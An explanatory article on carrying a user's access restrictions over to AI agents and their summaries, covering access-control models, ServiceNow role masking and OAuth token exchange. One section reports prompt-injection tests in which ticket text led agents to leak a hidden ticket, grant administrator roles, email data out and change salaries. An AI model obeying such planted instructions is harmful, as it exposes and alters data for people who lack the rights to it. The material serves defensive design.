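# How a user's access restrictions carry over to an AI agent and to the summaries it writes

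## What it means for an agent to inherit access, and for a summary to inherit restrictions

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that reads data and uses software tools to do a task for a user. Companies use agents to search mailboxes, read contracts, update customer records and write up what they find. Most of that data is under access control, the part of a computer system that determines who may open, change or delete what. Access control was developed for people, and for programs whose behaviour a programmer had fixed in advance. An agent chooses which records to open as it works, and the text it writes from them may reach people who could not have opened the records themselves. An organisation therefore has to decide how much of a user's access the agent should get, and whether the restrictions on a source also apply to text written from it.

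Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise two documents. Alice, Bob and Carol may read document A, while Alice, Carol and Dan may read document B. The agent works with Alice's access, so it may open both. It writes a one-page summary of them, and Alice has it sent to Bob. Bob now knows things from document B, which he may not read. Each system followed its own rules. The document store checked that Alice may read both documents, and the mail server checked that she may write to Bob. Sending the page to Dan would have leaked information from document A instead.

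### Lists, roles and attributes

Most company systems record who may open what in one of three ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes all three in its *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*.

An access control list (ACL) names the people and groups who may open a given document or record. For example, the list for document A might be "Alice, Bob, Carol". The owner sets the list before anyone asks for the document, and it stays in force until someone changes it. NIST warns that users accumulate privileges over time when owners forget to remove them from lists. An agent that works with Alice's access also gets any access she should have lost.

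Under role-based access control (RBAC), the organisation attaches permissions to roles, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. For example, managers may open salary reviews and analysts may not. This is easier to run than thousands of separate lists, but it works poorly when access depends on conditions. If only managers who have finished their privacy training may open a file, and only from the office, an administrator has to create a role for that group, and another for the next such case.

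Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying a rule to attributes of the person, the data, the action and the circumstances. NIST's example is a hospital rule that nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. The rule doesn't name individuals, so a new nurse practitioner has access as soon as the hospital records her job and department. It can also depend on the time of day or her location. NIST regards ACLs and RBAC as special cases of ABAC because an ACL tests only the person's identity and RBAC tests only their role.

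All three methods protect existing objects, but Alice's summary is a new one. Under an ACL, each object needs its own list, and under ABAC, a person or program has to record the attributes of every new document. The summary usually gets its initial permissions from its folder or mailbox. None of the three methods by itself copies the restrictions of A and B to the summary.

### Acting for a user, as the user, or under its own account

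*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for passing access between services, distinguishes two ways Alice's agent can use her access to request document B. With delegation, the agent acts on Alice's behalf and the request identifies both of them. With impersonation, the request identifies only Alice, so the document store cannot tell that it came from an agent. The standard allows an impersonator's rights to be limited to certain data, a short period or a single use. Even with those limits, the log will show that Alice opened document B when her agent did, and an administrator who wants to keep agents out of the salary files will have no agent identity to use in the rule.

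An agent can also have its own account. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service issues identities to agents and lets them use either rights that a user delegates or rights they hold directly. Where a system requires a user account, Microsoft offers a special kind for agents that work as "digital workers". It recommends against using ordinary human accounts because, it says, sign-in policies written for people do not apply correctly to agents.

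In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026), two researchers at Huawei, take a stricter position. They want every agent to have a distinct identity and to function only under a delegation from a user, which would rule out agents that act purely on their own rights. They also equate full, unconditional delegation with impersonation, which conflates how much access the agent has with whose name it uses. The internet standard keeps these separate. An agent could have all of Alice's rights and still sign each request as itself, which would make the log much more useful. At NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invited comments in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* on a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

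### What the agent can reach

Effective access means what an agent can in fact reach once the limits of the user, the agent and the task all apply. It is an intersection:

effective access = what the user may reach ∩ what the agent may reach ∩ what the task allows

Ordinary applications have long been limited by both their own permissions and their user's, as an agent is. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes an application that an administrator has authorised to update every profile in the company. An employee who may edit only her own profile still cannot use the application to edit her colleagues' profiles. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* states that the app "can never have more privileges than the signed-in user".

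Ibrahim and Li also make an agent's access depend on the circumstances of its work. In their model, a user who may view a folder can delegate that access to an agent for one hour, while the agent has a live session in the engineering department's workspace, which contains the folder. The agent may view the folder only while the user's right, the delegation, and the session in that workspace all hold. If the hour runs out or an administrator removes the session from the workspace, the intersection of the three is empty and the agent loses access, even though the user's own rights have not changed. A delegation can also carry other limits, such as a region, a maximum number of onward hand-offs, or a requirement that several people approve.

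Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested how much the task limit adds, using 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description was marked with the smallest set of permissions, out of fifteen, that the task required. The measure of exposure gave riskier permissions more weight. Compared with granting everything, limits by role removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding a small language model that predicted each task's needs raised this to 84.4%. Part of that gain came from withholding permissions that tasks needed. The model withheld at least one in 21% of the 100 test tasks, above the 10% ceiling that Noyan had set beforehand for practical use. The finding that task limits reduce exposure is convincing, since most tasks need a small part of what a role permits, but a deployment with that error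 rate would often interrupt people.

When an agent passes part of a job to another agent, access should only narrow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving the sub-agent only the resources its sub-task requires. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that no chain of hand-offs can exceed the original grant, provided a trusted component verifies every link and checks every action against it.

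The intersection rule assumes that the user's own access is correct. If Alice can open the board minutes because of a job she left four years ago, so can an agent acting for her, unless one of the other two limits excludes them. The rule also requires that systems can recognise the agent, which they can't do if it impersonates the user, and that somebody can state what the task needs. The last requirement can be hard to meet because an agent may discover which resource it needs only after looking at intermediate results, as Zhou and Zhang note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A limit fixed at the start will then be too tight for some tasks, and if an administrator loosens it to compensate, it will be too loose for others.

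### The confused deputy

An older problem arises when a program holds authority from more than one source. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff let the compiler write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

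A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its own licence, and Hardy writes that it had "no way to keep them apart". Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, so the compiler would not need to use its own licence for the user's output.

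Limiting the compiler to permissions it shared with the user would have protected the billing file. It would also have broken the compiler, which needed to write to the statistics file, because ordinary users presumably had no right to write to that file either. Many agents also need some access that their users lack.

An agent with its own account might be able to open document B and answer questions from anyone in the company. If Bob asks about B, the agent opens it on its own authority and gives him what the document store would have refused him. Requiring a delegation from Bob prevents this. However, Alice's agent holds her authority while it reads text that other people wrote, and an instruction hidden in that text may steer it. Wei and Xiong regard an agent with a user's credential as a deputy in Hardy's sense, except that a model generates its judgement. The intersection rule limits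 the harm to what Alice could access, which may be a great deal for a senior employee.

### Who may read the summary

Effective access is a set of resources. For Alice's task, it contains documents A and B, regardless of Bob's permissions. Whether Bob may read a summary of both documents depends on a second intersection, between the set of people allowed to read A and the set allowed to read B.

The reader set of a piece of data is the set of people allowed to read it. Derived content is anything produced from a source, whether a summary, an answer, a combined table or a trained model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state the rule that only those who may read all the sources may read what comes out of them. For Alice's summary this gives:

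{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Carol, Dan} = {Alice, Carol}

The agent may send the summary only if everyone who can see it is in that set. It may send the summary to Carol, but not to a group chat with Carol and Bob, because Bob is outside the set. Costa and colleagues build the check into FIDES, a system that tracks restrictions while an agent works.

A check at the moment of reading establishes only that Alice's agent may open document B now, before the summary exists and possibly before Alice has thought of Bob. It cannot determine whether Bob may read the summary. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, with a separate decision at each boundary the data crosses: opening the records, sending them to an outside processing service, showing the draft to a second agent for review, and delivering the result. Permission at one boundary does not imply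 permission at the next. If Alice names Bob at the outset, the agent can apply the reader rule early and open only document A, but this does not account for anyone to whom Bob later forwards the summary.

Alice could always have caused the same leak without an agent, because no ACL stops a person who has read document B from telling Bob about it. Organisations have relied on people's discretion and on the effort it takes to share information by hand. But an agent can draw on hundreds of documents in a few minutes, and Alice may not know that B was among them.

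Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access can block future reads but cannot recall information already delivered. If the owner removes Carol from document B on Tuesday, a summary she received on Monday stays in her mailbox. Before the agent reuses a copy it has kept, it needs to check the current access list.

The reader-set rule requires a complete record of what went into the text and reader sets that a computer can compare. Comparing them is difficult when document A has an ACL and document B has an ABAC rule, because B's readers are whoever satisfies the ABAC rule at the time, and that can change within a day. The reader-set rule also assumes that the source lists are right, so a document shared too widely can make the summary available too widely. It treats every source as if it had influenced every sentence, so Bob can't have the summary even if the agent opened document B only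 to confirm a date that also appears in A. Costa and colleagues accept this as the safe course because nobody can trace precisely which inputs shaped a language model's answer, though they concede that it may be overly conservative. The rule can also be too lenient, since two harmless facts can be sensitive when combined.

### Labels

To apply the rule when the sources are no longer available to check, a system has to attach the restriction to the data as a label, such as "Confidential" or a set of permitted readers. The idea goes back to the work of David Bell, Leonard LaPadula and Dorothy Denning in the 1970s. According to Wei and Xiong, this work shifted the basis of access decisions from a person's identity to the data's classification. Bell and LaPadula ordered labels from unclassified to top secret and barred a program that had read material at one level from writing it out at a lower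 one. Denning worked out how labels combine. For example, if the labels are "Public", "Internal" and "Confidential", a summary of an internal memo and a confidential one is confidential. Any rule that gives derived content a label from its sources is called label inheritance.

Reader sets also have an order, with the smaller set as the stricter label, but two sets can't always be compared. Neither document A's label nor document B's is stricter, because each document has one reader who can't read the other. The summary gets the loosest label that is at least as strict as both, which is again {Alice, Carol}. If the summary also draws on a third document that only Alice and Bob may read, only Alice may read her summary. This tendency of inherited restrictions to accumulate until little can be shared is called label creep.

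The remedy is declassification, an authorised decision to lift or loosen a restriction. The owner of document B might read the summary, find nothing sensitive in it and release it to Bob. In Wei and Xiong's model, such a release always requires authority, which permission to read the source does not provide. Alice may be able to read document B without having the authority to declassify any of it, and an agent that works with her access has no more authority than she does.

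## ServiceNow: running an agent with all or some of a user's roles

Companies use ServiceNow's online platform to handle IT tickets, HR requests, contracts and similar work. Its AI agents, marketed as Now Assist and more recently as ServiceNow Otto, read and update the records on that platform. An agent can work alone or as one step in an "agentic workflow", and acts through tools such as scripts and record searches. By default, an agent has all the roles of the user who started it. Since December 2025, administrators have been able to limit an agent to some of those roles with a feature called role masking.

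ServiceNow's *Exploring Access Control Lists* defines an ACL as a rule that protects one kind of action, such as reading or updating, on a table, record or field. The rule can require a role, an attribute such as being signed in, a condition on the record (for example, that the ticket is still open), or a particular result from a script. ServiceNow's ACLs are therefore broader than lists of names, and they combine role-based and attribute-based control.

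### From the request to the record

If Alice asks an agent to summarise the open tickets, the platform first checks whether she may start the agent. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, an administrator can open an agent to people with specified roles, to everyone who is signed in, or to the public, including guests. If the administrator specifies several roles, a user needs only one of them. The access control list (ACL) rule that sets who may start an agent doesn't affect what the agent may do once it is running. In earlier releases, the platform allowed access to any agent that had no ACL rule of its own. New installations now refuse access in that case, but companies that upgrade must opt in to the stricter default.

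The platform then determines which identity the agent runs under. An agent set to "dynamic user", the default, takes the identity and roles of whatever invoked it. An agent set to "AI user" runs under a dedicated account whose roles stay the same no matter who starts the agent. If a workflow runs as an AI user and calls a dynamic-user agent, the agent gets the AI user's roles, even if Alice started the workflow. Tools always run as dynamic users, so they take their roles from the agent that calls them. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that automatically started agents run in a system session because there is no user to inherit from.

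Role masking applies next, but only to dynamic users. An administrator lists the approved roles for an agent, and the agent keeps only those that the user who invokes it also holds. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* states that a mask can remove roles but never add them. Workflows, agents and some tools can each have a mask, and each mask reduces the roles left by the previous one.

The order of the checks affects the result. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, the platform tests the workflow's ACL rule against all of Alice's roles, then applies the workflow's mask. It tests the agent's ACL rule against the remaining roles, applies the agent's mask, and does the same for the tool. Alice may therefore be allowed to use an agent directly but not through a workflow whose mask removes a role the agent requires. A run can also fail because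 she lacks access to an agent or tool that the request would never have used, since the platform requires access to everything attached to the workflow.

Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes masking as a required part of the setup. But according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, an administrator with enough privileges can tick "allow all roles" to let an agent inherit all of a user's roles. ServiceNow recommends against this.

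Finally, the agent's tools have to satisfy the ACL rules on the tickets. Before a search, the platform uses roles alone to work out which fields the agent may see, because it has no records yet. After the search, it tests each record that came back, including against any conditions and scripts in the rules. The agent might see most tickets but not one about a security investigation, or it might see a ticket without one of its fields. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* describes agents as subject to the same ACL limits as standard users, so a company doesn't need to write a second set of rules for them. This last check depends partly on how a company has built its tools. Chen advises developers who write their own scripts for agents to use the platform's secure query function, which enforces the ACL rules.

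### Why intersecting roles differs from intersecting permissions

Suppose Alice's only role is "manager", which allows her to read salaries and tickets. The agent's mask allows only "support", which permits reading tickets. There are two ways to combine them:

roles: {manager} ∩ {support} = ∅

permissions: {salaries, tickets} ∩ {tickets} = {tickets}

ServiceNow's documentation describes the first case. The agent is left with no role, so it fails any ACL rule that requires one. It can't read the tickets, although Alice is allowed to read them and the administrator meant the agent to read them too. The ACL rule on tickets probably lists both roles. ServiceNow's *Configure an ACL rule* confirms that either role would be enough, but the agent has neither.

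More generally, let P(R) be everything that a set of roles R permits, let U be the user's roles, and let M be the roles in the mask. Then:

P(U ∩ M) ⊆ P(U) ∩ P(M)

Any role in both U and M adds its permissions to both sets, so intersecting roles never gives the agent more permissions than intersecting the permissions themselves would. It gives fewer when two different roles permit the same thing, as "manager" and "support" do here. The formula assumes that roles only add permissions. In principle, a company could write a script that refuses access to anyone with a "contractor" role. A mask that removed this role might also remove the refusal.

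A platform could intersect permissions by testing every record twice, once with Alice's roles and once with the roles in the mask, and allowing access only if both tests succeeded. Tickets would pass both tests, while salaries would fail the second. Comparing two lists of role names is simpler, and its errors wrongly deny access rather than wrongly grant it, but an administrator has to work around them.

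The administrator can work around this by giving Alice the "support" role in addition to her own. The agent then keeps "support" and loses "manager", as the administrator wanted. But someone has to do this for every manager who uses the agent, or create a narrow ticket-reading role and give it to everyone who needs it. Adding "manager" to the mask would also work, but it is less safe because it gives the agent access to the salaries as well.

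Masks can be long in practice. ServiceNow's *Configuring user access and data permissions for agentic workflows* lists at least seven roles for a contract workflow, including separate ones for contract managers, contract owners and people who handle obligations. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes how business units that share an agent can each add their own roles to its mask without affecting the others' entries. This is convenient, but someone who holds roles in two units will start the agent with both sets of roles, even for a task that concerns only one unit.

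### Choosing whose roles the agent gets

The differences are easiest to see with a second user. Bob holds only the "support" role, so he may read tickets but not salaries. Assume that both he and Alice may start the agent. It can then read the following:

| Setting | Started by Alice (manager) | Started by Bob (support) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic user, all roles | Salaries and tickets | Tickets |
| Dynamic user, mask allows "support" | Neither | Tickets |
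| AI user with "manager" | Salaries and tickets | Salaries and tickets |
| AI user with "support" | Tickets | Tickets |

Full inheritance is the easiest to set up because the company's existing rules continue to work, and neither person can see more through the agent than they could alone. However, an agent for summarising tickets can also read salaries whenever a manager uses it.

An AI user is useful when a job needs access that the person requesting it lacks. ServiceNow explains that the run will succeed "even when invoked by a user with lower privileges". This also makes the agent a potential confused deputy, because Bob, in the third row, can ask it about salaries that the platform would not show him. If a whole workflow runs as the AI user, the platform checks Bob's own roles only once, when he starts it, and every later check uses the AI user's roles. If an administrator opens such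 a workflow to everyone who is signed in, they can all in effect see the salaries too, unless something in the workflow restricts its answers.

A dedicated identity can also have limited access. The AI user with "support" never reads salaries, and it works for Alice, whom the mask blocked. But it would also read tickets for a colleague who has no access to them. ServiceNow recommends dynamic users unless there is a specific need for an AI user. That seems right for any agent that answers questions, since the answer should depend on who is asking. If a workflow needs an AI user, the administrator can put masks on the agents and skills it calls.

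A mask is set for each agent, so it doesn't change with the request. An HR agent that both answers questions about leave and corrects pay will have the roles for both jobs every time it runs. In Noyan's experiment, limits by role removed much less unnecessary access than limits by task, which suggests that masks help a company more if each agent has a narrow job.

### When someone else's text steers the agent

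In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested what happens when an agent working for an administrator reads a ticket written by a user with few privileges. ServiceNow's protection against malicious instructions was on in all his tests. AppOmni reports that the ticket's text led the agent to reveal the contents of a second ticket that the ACL rules hid from that user. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email information out of the system.

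Every access check in the ticket test worked as intended. The administrator was allowed to read the hidden ticket and edit the low-privilege user's ticket, where the agent put the copied text, and that user was allowed to read their own ticket. But the restriction on the hidden ticket didn't carry over to the copy. Role inheritance and masking control what an agent can reach, but they don't record where the text it writes came from.

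ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks of the settings involved. Costello agreed that the default configuration caused the behaviour, not a bug in the AI, but he called the discovery "alarming". AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in the subject, but ServiceNow's confirmation leaves little doubt about the behaviour. Little other outside evidence about these agents exists. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, found no third-party testing of them and lists AppOmni's work as research into a risk, not as an incident.

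AppOmni recommends that a person approve any action that changes records or sends email, and that companies separate agents with harmless jobs from those with powerful tools. ServiceNow offers this approval step as "supervised" mode. The safeguard depends on the administrator noticing that a proposed change has nothing to do with the original request, which is easier when the change adds an administrator role than when it edits one ticket among many.

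ServiceNow released role masking a month after The Hacker News published its account. A mask could stop an agent that handles tickets from assigning administrator roles, since handling tickets doesn't require that ability. It would do less to prevent the copying, because the agent must be able to read and edit tickets.

Masking would have been more useful in an internal test that ServiceNow's security team reportedly ran in 2025. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) relays an interview in which Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, said the team had talked an agent for routine HR requests into changing employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the compensation database, although it wasn't supposed to use it. If this second-hand account is accurate, the simplest remedy was to remove access that the agent never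 needed.

Removing all of an agent's permissions to change records would still leave some of the risk. *Attack What Matters*, a paper from ServiceNow's research group, says the problem arises because language models can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. In its case study of ServiceNow's assistant for security teams, hidden instructions manipulated the assistant's recommendations about phishing incidents. An agent that can only read and advise can therefore mislead an employee who has the authority to act on its advice.

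Inheritance also depends on the platform identifying the user correctly. The Hacker News (2026) described a separate flaw that could have let someone impersonate another user without signing in and do anything that user was allowed to do. A mask would have limited an agent in such a session to the approved roles that the impersonated user held. In October 2025, ServiceNow fixed the flaw on most of the systems it hosts, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

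ServiceNow has since demonstrated a "kill switch" for an agent that has already gone wrong. Fortune (2026) described a simulated attack in which one button revoked the agent's permissions and traced what it had done in every system it had accessed. The trace could help a company find out which records the agent had exposed.

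## OAuth token exchange: passing a user's authority from agent to agent

ServiceNow can work out an agent's roles because the user, the agent and the records are all on one platform. When an agent works across several companies' systems, each system needs proof of whom the agent represents and what it may do. The usual proof is an access token, a piece of data the agent attaches to each request. OAuth 2.0, the most widely used standard for access tokens, lets Alice give an application limited access to her data without giving it her password. Token exchange (RFC 8693) extends OAuth to cases where one service or agent calls another on her behalf.

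### Scopes

Alice signs in to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and approves a list of scopes. A scope is a string that names a kind of access, such as "files:read" or "mail:send". The server gives her agent a token with those scopes, and the agent presents it to the document store.

The token's scopes limit what the agent can do. As Ibrahim and Li point out, scopes don't define what Alice may open, so the document store still has to check her permissions. The agent can read document A only if the token includes "files:read" and Alice is on A's ACL.

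Each service defines its own scopes, and many are broad. For example, "files:read" might cover every file Alice can open. A single request can also cover more access than intended, because Jones and colleagues define the requested access as every requested scope at every requested service. Suppose an agent needs to read HR records and write documents. If it requests "read" and "write" for both systems in one token, it also requests permission to write HR records. Requesting two separate tokens would avoid this.

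### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose Alice's assistant wants a second agent to read the documents for it. The assistant could hand over its own token, but the second agent would then have all of the assistant's access, and the document store couldn't tell them apart. Token exchange produces a new token instead:

1. The assistant sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies Alice as the person it represents.
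2. It adds an actor token, which identifies the second agent. The standard makes this token optional and lets the server decide whether the new token will name both parties.
3. It names the service it wants the second agent to use and the scopes the job needs.
4. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Alice's token may include a "may_act" claim, which lists who is allowed to act for her.
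5. The server issues the new token, usually with an expiry time. In the example that Jones and colleagues give, the token lasts one minute.

The document store might receive a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "aud": "https://documents.example.com",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796461200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "alice-assistant" }
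  }
}
```

The first line names Alice as the subject. "aud" is the audience, the only service that should accept the token, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The outer "act" claim names the current actor, the document reader. The inner one names the assistant, which had the authority before the document reader did.

When the document store decides whether to allow a request, it may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors, such as the assistant, as "informational only", so the chain of actors is useful in a log but can't restrict access. Suppose a company bars Alice's assistant from the salary files but lets the document reader open them. If the assistant passes the job to the document reader, the document store has to ignore the assistant and consider only Alice and the document reader, who both have access.

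The authorisation server could prevent this by issuing a narrower token, but the standard doesn't require it to. The server would also need a scope that excludes salary files, unlike "files:read".

### Attenuation and macaroons

Attenuation is the rule that each hand-over may narrow authority but never widen it. If the assistant's authority is the set *C₁* and the document reader's is *C₂*, then *C₂* ⊆ *C₁*. With token exchange, whether this rule holds depends on how a company has configured its authorisation server. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) rates the standard as only partly supporting attenuation. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents.

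Macaroons, a token format from 2014, use cryptography to enforce attenuation, so anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it but can't remove any. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Computing the code without the key is impractical, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

To create a macaroon, the document store computes a code from its secret key *k* and an identifier *n*. The assistant then adds two restrictions before it passes the macaroon on:

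s₀ = HMAC(*k*, *n*)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "documents A and B only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 10:00")

Each code is the key for the next one. The document reader receives the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the key. It would need s₁ to remove the time limit, and it can't compute s₁ from s₂. The document store has *k*, so it can recompute the series and confirm that nobody has changed it. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

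The assistant can do all this without contacting an authorisation server. But the document store has to be able to interpret each restriction, and a thief can use a copied macaroon unless one of its restrictions ties it to its holder.

Attenuation also doesn't ensure that the first grant was right. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that picks an agent's scope by matching the scope's meaning to the task, then uses macaroons to prevent later agents from expanding it. If CAPMAS picks too broad a scope, every agent in the chain may inherit the excess permissions.

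### Revoking access in the middle of a task

Suppose the document reader has a token that is valid until 10:30, and at 10:00 the owner of document B removes Alice from its ACL. If the document store checks the ACL on every request, the next attempt to read B fails, even though the token is still valid.

If Alice instead cancels her assistant's authority, the document reader may keep working until 10:30, because she is still on B's ACL and the reader has its own token. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Some systems pass a cancellation on to later tokens, but the standard doesn't generally require this.

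Short lifetimes reduce this delay, but a long job then needs new tokens. The standard allows for refresh tokens, which an agent can use to get new access tokens when the user is no longer present. At each renewal, the authorisation server can check that Alice still wants the job done.

Ibrahim and Li avoid the delay by looking up the delegation each time an agent requests access. This requires every system to consult the same authorisation engine, which is easier inside one company than between several.

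An agent can also keep its access through a second grant after the first is cancelled. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets a shared agent continue as long as at least one independent chain of authority supports it. This makes sense when two people use the same agent, but an administrator who cancels one grant needs to know about the other.

Cancelling a token also doesn't undo work already under way. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose approval someone has since withdrawn. The system that sends the message needs to check the approval again when it sends it, not only when the agent queues it.

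### Which of the user's attributes should an agent inherit?

Under attribute-based access control (ABAC), the document store also needs facts about Alice. Some of them, such as her department and clearance, remain true when she isn't at work. An agent acting for her should inherit these, because otherwise it couldn't open anything her department's rules protect.

Other attributes, such as the user's location or how recently she signed in, describe a person who is present. The agent may be running in a data centre hundreds of miles away, and may still be running after she has gone home.

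It is less clear whether Alice's training should count for the agent. Her certificate remains valid overnight, but privacy training is meant to ensure that whoever handles personal data knows how, and her course didn't teach the agent anything. Her training still serves much of its purpose if only she will see the agent's answer, but it does less if the agent can send the data to other people without her review.

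Consider a rule that someone may read customer complaints only if they:

- work in the support department;
- have "Confidential" clearance;
- have completed privacy training;
- are in the office;
- have signed in within the past 30 minutes.

Alice meets all five conditions at 09:00, when she starts her agent. At 23:00 she is at home, but the agent is still running. The result depends on whose attributes the document store uses:

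| Who requests the complaints | 09:05 | 23:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice herself | Allowed | Refused |
| Agent with all her attributes, copied at 09:00 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent with only its own attributes | Refused | Refused |
| Agent with her lasting attributes, plus a live check on her location and sign-in | Allowed | Refused |

In the second row, the token lasts all day and records "in the office: yes" and "signed in recently: yes". The token therefore gives the agent access that Alice no longer has. Recording the time of her sign-in would be safer than recording "yes", because the document store could calculate that she had signed in 14 hours earlier.

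The last row is the best default because the agent never has access when Alice doesn't, but it also rules out overnight jobs. A company that wants overnight jobs should write a separate rule for agents, with conditions that make sense for software. For example, Ibrahim and Li describe an email agent that may read an employee's mailbox only while the agent is operating inside the company network, wherever the employee is.

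Attributes that restrict access should always pass to the agent. If a rule denies access to contractors, leaving "contractor" out of the token would give the agent more access than its user has. A ServiceNow role mask can cause the same problem by removing a role that a script uses to deny access. But Jones and colleagues also advise putting only the minimum necessary data in a token, so it may be better for the document store to look up some attributes itself.

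### Standards for agents in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors renew it. In June 2026, the OAuth group discussed how to choose among its many drafts on AI. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), participant George Fletcher said there was "too much for one person to read".

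One of the more advanced proposals is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It describes how to apply existing standards to agents rather than defining a new protocol. By September, an IETF working group on the identity of software services had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard.

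Several individual proposals address gaps in token exchange:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors. They define six ways to do it, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Their draft expires on 17 December 2026.
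- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent "act" claim across different kinds of token and a way to record what type of actor it names. This would help a company write an ABAC rule that applies only to AI agents. The April version expired on 1 November.
- Kumar (2026) combines token exchange with attenuation and with tokens that only their intended holder can use. This draft runs until March 2027.
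- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. Their draft runs until January 2027.

None of these individual drafts is a standard, so a company that builds on one may have to change its system later.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its July 2026 rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), make authorisation optional. If a server supports it over the web, an agent's software must name that server when requesting a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it receives to another service. To call that service, the server needs a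 separate token. Token exchange is one way to get it, although MCP doesn't list RFC 8693 among its underlying standards.

MCP recommends that agents begin with few scopes and ask for more when a server refuses a request for lack of scope. The agent should ask for its old scopes along with the missing ones, so it keeps access it still needs. This avoids a broad grant at the start, but the agent's access can grow steadily during a long task.

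Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without any authentication. The survey's researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Companies can also manage MCP access through the system their employees use to sign in. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that an extension for this was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. In Anthropic's version, an administrator approves a connection once and employees inherit access through their existing groups and roles. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says this can keep access up to date when someone changes department or leaves.

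Atlassian, which makes workplace software, describes its version, in which the employer's sign-in system issues a short-lived, signed statement about the user for one service. Atlassian's server checks the statement and applies its local rules. The employer therefore controls which services Alice's agent may connect to, while each service controls what the agent may open there.

NIST's project on agent identity, on which Booth and colleagues invited comments, doesn't set requirements that companies must follow.

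### Three attempts to limit agents more precisely

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions on particular resources because ordinary scopes can be too broad. For example, a calendar application can arrange its data by year, month and day, so a user can let an agent read only June 2026. When the agent makes a request, the application works out which permissions it needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from these and allows the request only if none remain.

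The AC4A paper demonstrates this with an agent that books a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent couldn't read July or add an event on 29 June. It needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the user's credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used web pages, where AC4A hid the parts the agent wasn't allowed to see.

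Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests on purpose and didn't measure error rates. Their demonstration shows that such narrow limits are possible, but not how often they would interrupt real work. They think the main practical problem is that someone has to write and maintain a mapping from each application's functions to permissions. A mistake in that mapping can give an agent too much access. Even a correct permission can reveal more than the user expects. For example, an agent allowed to read only this week's calendar can see that a meeting repeats weekly, and so learn about next week.

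Ibrahim and Li take a different approach, using an engine that stores the relationships between people, agents and resources. They prove that the engine grants an agent access only if the user's access right, the delegation and the session are all valid, even after authority has been handed over several times. The proof assumes that every request goes through the engine.

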